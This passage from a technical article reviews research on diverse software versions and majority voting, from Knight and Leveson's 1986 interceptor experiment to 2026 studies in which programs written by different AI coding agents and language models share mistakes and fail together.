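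Specification faults are probably the most preventable cause of coincident failures. Bishop found that fairly formal notations helped because they leave less room for omissions and ambiguity. Some projects have given each team a different specification, but those specifications may not be equivalent. Strict procedures for answering questions and distributing corrections also seem to work. UCLA's landing-program experiment had only two shared faults related to the specification, one caused by illegible text and the other by a team's failure to act on a correction. In the flight-control experiment that Lyu published in 1993, no such faults remained after acceptance testing.

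These procedures involve some communication, which conflicts with the aim of isolating the teams as much as possible. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, treat this as a trade-off. A correction sent to all the teams removes a likely shared fault, but it may also spread one team's way of looking at the problem. It can make each version less likely to fail while making the remaining failures more likely to coincide. The best arrangement on average may therefore be less than complete isolation. When Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 airliner, it was similarly concerned that keeping the teams apart would restrict discussion between software and system engineers, which it considered an important defence against errors in the requirements.

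If the specification is clear, complete and wrong, extra versions are no help at all. They will all do the wrong thing correctly.

### The same misconception, or merely the same input

Clarifying a specification does not remove mistakes that come from programmers' own misunderstandings. Knight and Leveson had carefully revised theirs, but four of their programmers still compared cosines when they should have compared angles. The twenty NASA programs, which calculated an aircraft's acceleration from sensors, some of which might be faulty, also shared faults, including one that appeared in five of the programs. Bishop attributes these shared faults largely to programmers misunderstanding the specification or the problem itself.

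Common misconceptions make some inputs harder than others. If a quarter of programmers share a false belief, θ is about a quarter on every input where that belief leads to a wrong answer.

Versions can also fail together when their programmers don't share a mistaken belief. Brilliant and colleagues found that mistakes in unrelated parts of the interceptor programs caused failures on the same inputs, because certain inputs are special cases that cause trouble in several parts of the solution. For instance, three radar points that lie almost in a straight line might cause errors in one program's calculation of an angle and in another's calculation of the circle through the points. The two faults would be in different functions and would not resemble each other.

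In the NASA programs, for example, one module had to decide which sensors were faulty so that the rest of the program could ignore them. Two versions had different faults in this module, but both faults were likely to matter when a sensor's status changed. A version that then used too many sensors and one that used too few would both get the acceleration wrong, and Bishop notes that this would cause a burst of coincident failures.

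If failures cluster around special cases, a program that fails on one input should often succeed on another very close to it. Knight and Ammann tested this on the interceptor programs by moving every radar point a tiny distance in a random direction and running the faulty program again. Larger movements made the program less likely to fail again. But Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. That fits the failure regions Knight and Ammann had mapped, which varied greatly in size.

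This makes it harder to design diversity into a system. Recording known misconceptions and training programmers to avoid them would prevent some of the shared faults, but it would help less with inputs that are hard to handle for many different reasons.

### Error masking

Programs can fail together even when their errors are unrelated. Bishop and F. D. Pullen discovered this in a follow-up to PODS. They modified early versions of the programs so that they could switch on individual faults, then measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input.

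As expected, most of the pairs with high dependency factors involved faults from the specification. But some clusters of pairs had nearly the same high factor and no apparent connection. Their faults were different, used different input data, and caused failures at different rates.

The explanation was an OR operation, which made the program's output 1 if any of several conditions was true. If a program wrongly evaluates one condition as true, the error affects the output only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the output is 1 anyway. Bishop compares the OR to a shutter that hides errors until it opens. The input data control the shutter, and both programs receive the same data, so it tends to open for both at once.

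The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let the shutter be open on a fraction *P*₀ of inputs, and let the two programs have unrelated internal errors at rates *a* and *b*. Their visible failure rates are *aP*₀ and *bP*₀. Both fail visibly when both errors occur and the shutter is open, which has probability *abP*₀. The dependency factor is therefore

*abP*₀ / (*aP*₀ × *bP*₀) = 1/*P*₀.

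If the shutter opens on 1 input in 50, the factor is 50, however rare the errors are. This is the formula 1/*h* again, except that the hard inputs are now the ones that expose errors. The pairs in a cluster had nearly the same factor because *a* and *b* cancel out.

The interceptor program uses many OR operations. Many of its fifteen conditions are met if any group of radar points has a certain property, so a mistake about one group makes no difference if another group has that property. Bishop and Pullen's analysis indicated that masking could produce dependency factors of 10 to 100 in this program. Bishop concluded that the program might be "something of a 'worst case'" for masking.

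That is another reason not to expect Knight and Leveson's factor of 10 in other software. The factor falls within the range that masking could explain, though this doesn't prove that masking produced it. The cosine and straight-line mistakes were also real shared faults, regardless of how the logic affected their visibility. Masking can't account for dependence in general, either. The NASA and UCLA problems were mostly arithmetic, which leaves little room for masking, yet coincident failures still limited the gain from using several versions.

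Bishop also found some pairs of faults that never made both programs fail on the same input. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. The correct answer was always 0 or 1, so at least one program was always right. The negative correlation in Littlewood and Miller's theory can therefore arise in real programs, though here the teams produced it by accident.

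### Measuring the difficulty function

For nearly twenty years, the difficulty function was only a theoretical idea because nobody had enough programs written to the same specification. Then researchers at City University in London gained access to the Online Judge, a website where people around the world submit solutions to programming problems and have them checked automatically.

Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen (2004), in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, analysed more than 6,000 programs written for one fairly simple problem. They recorded which inputs each program failed on and used the combined records to estimate θ for each input. Different programs often failed on exactly the same set of inputs, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake. Even so, the difficulty function was fairly flat, and the expected gain from using more than one version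 was close to what it would be if the versions failed independently.

Those two findings are compatible. Common mistakes raise the dependency factor only if they make some inputs much harder than others. If all the mistakes together cause failures on every input about equally often, θ is nearly constant and its variance is close to zero. So the theory also allows a good result, a dependency factor near 1, for a real problem.

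*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a later and much larger study, suggests that whether programs fail independently may depend on how reliable they are. Van der Meulen selected programs from a collection of over 2.5 million and ran them on thousands of inputs for most problems. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. For reliable programs, using a pair reduced the probability of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100 on average. That is a big improvement, but if each program fails on 1 input in 10,000, independent failures would reduce it by a factor of 10,000.

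This pattern fits the explanation Knight and Leveson considered for the shared faults in their own experiment, which is that testing catches most individual mistakes but misses the misconceptions that programmers share. Poor programs contain many kinds of blunders, which may cause failures across a wide range of inputs. As programmers correct these blunders, the remaining failures are concentrated on fewer inputs, and the dependency factor rises.

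The Online Judge is an unusual source of programs, though. The problems are small, the participants choose which to attempt, and they debug their programs with little feedback beyond the message "Wrong Answer". They also submit repeatedly, so the collection includes many attempts that no engineer would have put into service. Its great advantage is size, with thousands of programs for a single problem compared with Knight and Leveson's 27.

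## How much does voting help when failures are correlated?

Voting can make a system many times more reliable even if the versions often fail together. Knight and Leveson's result shows only that failures were dependent. It doesn't show that diversity is useless, although Littlewood and colleagues note that people, especially in the US, have often cited it as a reason not to use diverse software. To find out whether voting is worthwhile, you compare the vote's reliability with that of a single version, not with what independence would predict.

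### The interceptor programs

Knight and Leveson's 27 versions can be combined into 2,925 groups of three. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives averages over all of these groups. A single version failed on about 698 of the million inputs, and a majority vote among three failed on about 37, so voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives the rounded rates 0.0007 and 0.00004, which imply a factor of roughly 17.

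If the versions had failed independently, the gain would have been about 640. When three versions have failure rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, independence implies that a majority fails with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

The last term is negligible here. The average over all groups is therefore three times the average product of two different versions' failure rates, which follows from the published failure counts:

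- The 27 versions failed 18,962 times in all. The square of this total, about 359.6 million, is the sum of the products for every pairing of versions, counting each pair in both orders and each version with itself.
- Pairings of a version with itself contribute about 104.2 million, which leaves 255.3 million.
- There are 27 × 26 = 702 pairings left, so the average product is about 363,700. Dividing by a million twice, to turn both counts into rates, gives 3.64 × 10⁻⁷.
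- Three times this is 1.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 failure per million inputs.

By these counts an average version failed on 702 inputs (slightly more than the 698 above), and 702 / 1.09 is about 640.

The vote therefore failed about 34 times as often as it would have if failures were independent, but still 95% less often than an average version. Someone who relied on the independence calculation would have greatly underestimated the failure rate, but would still have had a much better system than most of the single versions.

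These are averages, but a real project gets only one group of three. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. That was bound to happen, since six of the versions never failed. However, 335 of the 2,925 groups include at least two of those six, so a majority vote in those groups would have been correct on all million inputs.

### Later experiments

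The twenty NASA programs, which calculated an aircraft's acceleration from its sensors, gave a less encouraging result. Twenty teams of two wrote them at four American universities, as *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* describes. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) count sixty programmers, including those who certified the programs. Eckhardt's team ran each version on about 900,000 inputs.

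According to Bishop, an average group of three still failed about a quarter as often as a single version, but results varied widely between groups. In 60% to 80% of groups, depending on the operating mode, voting eliminated every failure. This is not surprising, because ten of the twenty versions had no known faults, so half of all possible groups contained at most one faulty version. But in a tenth of the groups, voting reduced failures by 20% or less.

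The gain also depended on conditions. The researchers simulated various sensor failures, which produced six states, and Littlewood and colleagues give an average for each. The table lists the states in order of single-version reliability, from highest to lowest.

| Average version fails on, per million inputs | Vote of three fails on, per million inputs | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2 times |
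| 73 | 17 | 4 times |
| 83 | 17 | 5 times |
| 472 | 140 | 3 times |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

The overall gain from voting depends on how much weight each state gets. Equal weights give a 13-fold gain, because the two worst states account for nearly all the failures. Knight and Leveson quote overall failure rates of 0.006 and 0.0002, which would imply a 30-fold gain. Bishop's figure of 4 is closer to the gain in most states, including all those where the versions were fairly reliable before voting.

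There is no comparable number for UCLA's landing-program experiment, in which six teams each used a different programming language, because the published papers report fault counts but neither failure rates nor a test of independence. After acceptance, two of the six versions were found to contain the same fault. Of the 20 possible groups of three, 4 include both of those versions, so the fault could defeat a vote there. The other 16 groups contain at most one version with the fault, which the other two would normally outvote. How often this would matter depends on how many inputs trigger the fault, which the papers don't report.

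An experiment at the University of Iowa with the avionics company Rockwell used a revised version of the UCLA specification and had better results. *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (Lyu and He, 1993) reports that 40 students in 15 teams wrote the programs. Bishop's figures cover twelve versions. After their first acceptance test, an average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, or about 58 times if the voting system also corrected errors. He attributes the improvement over the NASA programs largely to better versions with fewer shared faults. After a second acceptance test, eleven of the twelve had no known faults, so no group of three could contain a faulty majority, but a single version picked at random also had an 11 in 12 chance of having no known faults.

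Error correction lets a failed version rejoin the others. UCLA's system did this by replacing the failed version's internal values with values taken from the rest. This requires every version to keep the same internal variables, so the UCLA researchers had to forbid programmers from adding their own. Knight and Leveson objected that such rules make the programs more alike, which could increase the number of shared faults. The increase from 13 to 58 suggests that error correction can be worth that risk, but nobody ran the same experiment without the rules to measure their effect.

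Voting does little for poor programs even when their failures are close to independent. In Kelly's experiment at UCLA, single versions failed on 27% of the test cases and three-version votes failed on 20%. If three versions each failed on 27% of cases independently, their vote would still fail on 18%. The comparison is rough because the versions were not equally bad and there were only 100 test cases, but it suggests that dependence was not the main problem.

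Experiments with professional programmers have generally been too small for this kind of averaging. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues describes one that used two versions built to commercial standards. The system ran the main version, checked its result, and switched to the other version if the check failed (a "recovery block"). This prevented about 70% of the failures the main version would have had alone.

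Van der Meulen's much larger study of programs from the Online Judge found a hundredfold gain for pairs of reliable programs, but it didn't cover majority votes. With three versions, a majority vote can fail when any of the three pairs fails together, so it fails between one and three times as often as an average pair does. If van der Meulen's figure reflects how often both programs failed, a vote among three such programs would make failures between 33 and 100 times rarer. That is a larger gain than in most of the university experiments, although his programs were also much smaller.

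Van der Meulen also reviews research on commercial products developed separately by different companies. Ilir Gashi examined bug reports for four database systems and found very few bugs that affected more than one product, and none that caused failures in more than two. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts ran nine seismic data processing packages on the same input and found that their results could differ in the first or second decimal place because of software errors. The database result is encouraging, but bug reports don't show how often faults cause failures, so it doesn't give a gain to compare with the others.

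### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Whether a gain of 19 justifies paying for three versions depends on how much the same money could improve a single version. Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions would usually be the better investment. As Littlewood and colleagues summarise his argument, voting among three versions of ordinary quality improves reliability more than the best development methods improve a single version, even after allowing for correlated failures. He also thought the advantage of voting would grow as the required reliability increased, because voting improves reliability more when the versions are better.

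Hatton's argument gets some support from the diminishing returns of testing. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further fault takes longer to find and removing it makes less difference. The 2001 review cites an analysis of some large IBM systems in which a third of the faults discovered would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Tripling the budget for testing one program may therefore achieve very little.

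In their reanalysis, Littlewood and colleagues question the assumption that better versions gain more from voting. They simulated a better development process by removing the worst interceptor versions one at a time. The gain fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose erratically to 92 after fifteen. They read the overall trend as supporting Hatton. But the NASA versions gained more from voting in the states where they failed most (12 and 64) than in the rest (2 to 5).

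The two trends may differ because the versions improved in different ways. Removing the worst interceptor versions raised the proportion that never failed. After fifteen removals, six of the twelve remaining versions had never failed, and half of the possible groups contained at least two of those six. The NASA versions had the same faults in all six states. In states where few of those faults mattered, the remaining failures may have been mostly shared. If so, voting becomes more effective when improvement leaves more versions free of faults, and less effective when it leaves all the versions with the same few faults.

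Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that the gain can rise or fall and that nobody can reliably predict which, so Hatton's argument doesn't hold as a general rule, though it may still be right for particular projects.

When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, they knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the money. In that experiment, Shimeall and Leveson compared voting with finding and removing faults before the software goes into use. Extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused correlated failures, so moving money from one method to the other would not have dealt with those faults.

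Comparing the versions' outputs can also help engineers find faults before the software goes into service. Bishop reports that comparison found 123 of 270 faults in an experiment by Leveson and Shimeall, as many as any other method they tried. On the interceptor programs, comparison found 18 of 27, the same number as more laborious methods. In a repeat of the PODS reactor experiment, it found 31 of 33.

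The PODS result may be better partly because the researchers examined all three programs after any disagreement. In the other two experiments, a fault counted as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty version, so faults went unnoticed whenever two wrong versions outvoted a correct one. Investigating a disagreement may therefore be more useful than settling it by vote, at least when there is time.

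Run-time checks, which test whether a program's own results are plausible, are a cheaper alternative to a second version. Van der Meulen found that they also reduced failures, but much less than a second version did, and far less consistently. A check helps only if it catches the kind of mistake the programmer made.

Three versions don't cost exactly three times as much as one. They need only one set of requirements, although Littlewood and colleagues note that it may have to be more precise, and managers have to coordinate several teams. But coding was a large part of the cost, and Shape of Code observes that AI has made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. This makes Hatton's side of the argument more attractive, though the gain from voting is still as hard to predict.

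### What testing cannot confirm

Some systems need far greater reliability than any of these experiments could have measured. For example, critical airliner software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1991) argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't confirm a failure rate that low, whether the system runs one version of the software or several.

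A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

If versions failed independently, engineers could establish that a system was extremely reliable from the versions' individual failure rates, without observing the system's own rate directly. Suppose each of three versions runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. Engineers can measure a rate like that, since a million runs take less than twelve days. If failures are independent, a majority vote fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

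Without independence, the probability that the vote fails is

P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2P(all three fail).

When failures are correlated, engineers can't calculate the joint probabilities, the chances that particular versions fail together, by multiplying the versions' individual failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli calculate that if engineers know only that each version fails on one run in a million, the system's chance of failing within an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. To rule out the higher values, engineers would have to measure the joint probabilities directly. In a system that is reliable enough, each joint probability is no larger than the failure probability of the whole system, so measuring it takes at least as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure probability.

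A long test without any coincident failures can be misleading. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures happen once in 10 million hours. There is about a 92% chance that a hundred years of testing would reveal no coincident failures. Engineers might then assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

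A mathematical model of dependence would not solve the problem, because someone would have to show that it was correct for extremely rare failures. Engineers can't derive such a model from physical laws, since programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and they can test it only on programs that fail much more often. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore show that independence is false for ordinary programs, but can't establish it for extremely reliable ones.

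A voted system can still be extremely reliable, but nobody can demonstrate extreme reliability by testing. Testing can show that a system meets more modest requirements. In a 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that about 46,000 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a safety system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Such a test treats the system as a whole, so it works whether or not the parts fail independently.

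### What industry and regulators do

Airbus uses diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Bishop explains that one computer monitors another running different software, and the pair shuts down if their results differ by more than a set amount. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over. This diversity gave extra confidence in airliners that relied on software more than any before them, but their certification did not depend on its benefits.

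By 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a system with diverse software. They considered this only weak evidence that diversity had helped. Versions had disagreed in service, but temporary hardware faults could have caused some of the disagreements, and manufacturers said the software faults they had found were not dangerous. A single version might therefore have been safe too.

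Like Airbus, Boeing used different types of processor, but it rejected diverse software for its 777 so that its engineers could keep talking to each other. The companies' different choices about software don't necessarily mean they disagreed about how often separately written programs fail together. Extra versions can't correct a wrong requirement, so a company that worries more about requirements has good reason to put communication first.

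Regulators have mostly let manufacturers decide whether to use diverse software. The 1992 civil aviation guidelines did not require it. A company could offer it in place of some standard checks, but had to demonstrate the particular benefit it claimed. But Van der Meulen reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends diverse programming for its three lower levels of safety requirement and highly recommends it for the top level.

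Nuclear engineers have an advantage over aircraft designers, because a reactor can usually shut down safely. Bishop describes the CANDU reactor design, in which two different computer systems each control a separate shutdown mechanism. Either can stop the reactor on its own, so there is no vote, and the protection fails only if both fail. For Sizewell B, the original target was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands on the main protection software. A later study showed that 1 in 1,000 would still be tolerable, and the British nuclear inspectorate accepted that figure.

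Most industrial uses of diverse software also avoid a problem that arises when there is more than one right answer. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching the same section of track. A signalling system can safely stop either train and let the other through, but two correct programs might make opposite choices. The designers then have to add rules that make the versions agree at each important decision, and these rules may make the programs more alike. The problem is much smaller if the output is an on-or-off value, or if small differences between the versions soon correct themselves.

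Engineers can also apply diversity to the whole system instead of just its software. An aircraft, for example, may have several instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical principles. Bishop suggests that this may be a better use of money than writing more versions of one program, because it gives some protection when the requirements are wrong. He considers N-version programming a reasonable choice where no such alternative exists and the requirements are well established, as they are for railway signals.

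## Do programs written by different developers' AI models fail together?

Programs written by different developers' AI models fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Two 2026 studies measured this in AI-written programs. In both, voting among several programs was more reliable than an average single program, but shared mistakes eliminated part of the gain expected from independent failures, about a third in one study and more than half in the other.

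### The interceptor experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. They used five: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, Cursor with its own Composer models, and OpenCode, which ran Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma. The agents ran 23 models in total, and each model attempted the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal, making 69 attempts.

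Every agent received the 1986 specification word for word, with sample inputs and a comparison function like those the students had. The prompt suggested no algorithm. The size of the acceptance test, the million random inputs and the definition of failure were also the same as in 1986.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Of the other 21, 12 never produced the required program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code points out that the agents got no chance to fix a rejected program. All 6 of Cursor's attempts passed, compared with 13 of 15 for Claude Code, 11 of 15 for Codex, 10 of 18 for OpenCode and 8 of 15 for Gemini.

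Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs, compared with only 6 of the 27 programs written by students. Another 20 failed fewer than 1,000 times each, and the last one failed 10,469 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts 115. That gives a dependency factor of 3.7, which looks much better than the students' factor of 10. But the one very bad program distorts it. The 48 programs failed about 18,597 times in all, so the other 47 account for only 8,128 of those failures. Under independence, the bad program would fail together with one of the others about

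10,469 × 8,128 / 1,000,000 ≈ 85 times.

Pairs that include this program account for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected if failures were independent. Without it, the expected number falls to about 30. The observed number would hardly change, because the program was in only one of the three languages, and within each language programs failed together on 419 inputs. The dependency factor for the other 47 programs is therefore at least 13.

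### The circle mistake

Nearly all the coincident failures come from two of the program's fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both require the program to decide whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. If no angle of the triangle they form is wider than 90 degrees, it is the circle through all three points (the *circumcircle*). If one angle is wider, the smallest circle is the one whose diameter is the triangle's longest side. Many of the programs used the circumcircle in both cases.

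The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18. If each of these groups lost the vote 419 times and the other groups never lost, the average across all groups would be 130.96 failures, close to the 130.99 that Ron and colleagues report. The Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, but they also failed together on 419 inputs, so the circle mistake must be the cause.

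Sixteen of the 18 programs seem to have failed on exactly those inputs and no others. Eight programs in Rust, four in Pascal and four in Python would account for the number of perfectly matching pairs in each combination of languages. None of the accepted Codex programs failed on any input, and each of the other four agents must have written at least one of the 16. If only three agents had written them, at least 35 of the matching pairs would have consisted of two programs by the same agent, and Ron and colleagues found only 34 such pairs.

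A change of language could not have prevented this mistake, because it is about geometry. The standard formula for a circle through three points gives the right answer for many triangles, so a programmer in any language can easily stop there without handling the rest. The students' straight-line fault in 1986 was similar. Ron and colleagues say that shared training data and related models may have contributed to several companies' models making the circle mistake, but they did not test either.

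The acceptance test was also unlikely to catch the mistake. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases. Condition 2 involves the same geometry, but few programs failed on it, probably because of the masking that Bishop found. Condition 2 is met if any three consecutive points don't fit in the circle, and with up to 100 points, another group usually meets it even if a program misjudges one. Conditions 9 and 14 use points that are a set number of places apart in the list, which may leave only one or a few groups, so misjudging one is more likely to change the answer.

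Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is hard to accept for the circle mistake, because Knight and Leveson's specification clearly refers to points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius. Two other conditions, 3 and 10, were ambiguous. They compare an angle with a threshold, and programmers could measure the angle in either direction under the specification. The two directions are mathematically equivalent, but the limited-precision comparison can give different answers in borderline cases. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the opposite direction from the reference program and so were counted as wrong, although the specification permitted their choice. At most 10 of the 429 coincident failures can have come from this ambiguity or any other cause besides the circle mistake.

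The dependency factors given so far count an input once, however many programs fail on it, so they understate the effect of a mistake shared by 18 programs. Eighteen programs make 153 pairs, so the 419 inputs alone produced 153 × 419 = 64,107 joint failures by pairs. If all 48 programs had failed independently, we would expect about 116 across all pairs and all million inputs. The observed count is about 550 times that. The same calculation for the students' programs gives a factor of about 36.

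| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Dependency factor, counting inputs | 10 | 3.7 |
| Dependency factor, counting pairs | 36 | 550 |
| Gain from voting among three | 19 times | 3 times |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average than the students', although the random inputs may not have been equally hard in the two experiments. But the failures of the agents' programs were much more concentrated. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which programs can become more reliable and less independent at the same time.

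The failures of programs from different agents were only a little less alike than those of programs from the same agent. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from a single agent and 55% of pairs from two different agents.

### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for every group of three programs. The groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

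A vote among three programs can fail only where at least two of them fail, which happened on just 429 inputs. Voting therefore removed the roughly 10,000 failures that only the worst program had. It helped much less with the circle mistake, which three in eight programs had made. On the 419 inputs, a randomly chosen program had a 38% chance of failing, and a vote among three randomly chosen programs had a 31% chance of failing. With groups of five, that chance would still be 27%.

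Nearly all the improvement in the average thus came from outvoting one program. Without that program, voting lowers the average only from about 173 failures to 123, a factor of 1.4. If all 48 programs had kept their failure rates but failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

Including a developer whose models avoid the common mistake makes a large difference to a vote. Any group with at least two Codex programs was right every time, but so was each Codex program by itself. If 18 of 48 programs make a mistake, the chance that 11 programs picked at random all avoid it is less than 1%, so OpenAI's models probably had an advantage on this problem. However, this calculation assumes the 11 programs are independent, and programs from one developer tend to get the same things right and wrong.

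Choosing the most popular answer can fail in the same way on other programming tasks. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) covers ten models from five families on three sets of problems. Choosing by consensus often picked popular but incorrect programs, which the paper calls the "popularity trap". Favouring diverse solutions worked better, and achieved up to 95% of what would be possible if a correct program were chosen every time any model had written one.

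### Had the models seen the problem before?

Solutions to the interceptor problem are easy to find online. KTH, the university in Stockholm where Ron and Monperrus work, has set it as coursework. *Assignment #1* (KTH, 2022) required student groups to put their solutions on a development platform such as GitHub. *Decide*, by Mannertorn, Næss and colleagues, is a public solution to a version of the specification that Monperrus helped adapt. *DECIDE REPORT* is another public solution to the problem.

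Models may therefore have learned from earlier solutions. Remembering correct code would make the programs look more reliable than they would be on a new problem, while remembering code with the circle mistake could lead different companies' models to repeat it. The result would still be meaningful in the second case, because developers who train on much of the same public code will have the same difficulty elsewhere, but 550 would be a poor guide to problems that nobody has solved in public.

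The experiment was also limited to a single specification, which Bishop thought might be close to a worst case because its logic hides so many errors. Each model wrote only one program per language. Ron and colleagues expect another run to change the exact counts, and it might well change which developers' programs had the circle mistake.

### A test on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more problems and repeated attempts. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models from six developers. Each model wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step first, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination was attempted five times, for a total of about 200,000 programs.

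The researchers chose the problems from a collection of 1,651, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard for earlier models and those with short solutions. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests. They ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, with ten ordinary inputs and an average of 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

To find out how much shared failures cost, Nogueira and colleagues calculated what fraction of the possible gain from voting a group actually achieved. For each group of three or five programs, they needed three numbers:

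- the average reliability of the programs on their own, where a program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test;
- the reliability of their majority vote;
- the reliability the vote would have if each program failed the same number of tests, but independently of the others.

The realised gain is the improvement in accuracy from voting, divided by the improvement voting would have brought if the programs had failed independently. For example, if single programs are right 88% of the time, a vote is right 90% of the time, and a vote under independence would have been right 93% of the time, the realised gain is (90 − 88)/(93 − 88), or 0.4. A value of 1 means voting worked as well as it would have under independence, and 0 means it made no difference.

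| What the programs have in common, or not | Groups of three: all the same | Groups of three: mixed | Groups of five: all the same | Groups of five: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models captured 44% of the possible gain, compared with about a quarter for repeated attempts by a single model. In groups of three, each of the twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than from further attempts of its own. A mixed group has at least two different models, which could come from the same company, such as two versions of Claude Haiku. But 59 of the 66 possible pairs combine models from different developers, so the 44% mostly reflects mixing developers.

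The absolute improvement was small, with average reliability rising from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. No mixture did better than the best model alone. OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself, and its best combination, with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97. As with Codex, voting was most useful to someone who did not know which model was best.

The benefit of mixing models depended heavily on which ones were paired. GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and groups of five programs drawn from those two achieved 69% of the possible gain. At the other extreme, voting among five programs by two weak models, from Mistral and Alibaba, was worse than using one program. Stronger models' failures generally overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that many weaker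 ones made.

Programs written with different prompts were almost as likely to fail on the same tests as programs written with the same prompt, even when a prompt asked for an unusual approach. Brilliant and colleagues had similarly concluded that minor changes to how human programmers worked made little difference to whether their programs failed together.

### Edge cases and hidden similarities

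Nogueira and colleagues also compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. On average, the actual number was higher by 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and by 3.39 on edge cases. They conclude that failures are more strongly correlated on edge cases.

That is plausible, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because this measure rises with the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures would score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on 21. The average was about two-thirds of the maximum on ordinary inputs and about three-quarters on edge cases, a much smaller difference than between the raw scores. Using different models did matter more on edge cases, where programs by different models scored 0.78 lower than programs by the same model, compared with 0.36 lower on ordinary inputs. The extra tests would explain only part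 of that increase.

The researchers then examined about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems by hand. In one problem, the correct answer depended on how values were arranged on a grid. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the arrangement. In another problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they counted step by step instead of using a single calculation. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

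Voting can still help when the same misconception makes programs fail on different inputs. But a developer who tests a few inputs and sees different failures could easily conclude that two models have different weaknesses when they have the same one.

Contest problems may also have been in the models' training data. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this can't explain much of the correlation, because a memorised solution would usually be correct and their comparison covers only programs that failed some test. But the models could have memorised mistakes too. On the other hand, contest problems are short and precisely specified, with one correct answer, so there is little ambiguity to cause shared failures. Larger projects might have more shared failures.

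### Would stronger models fail together less?

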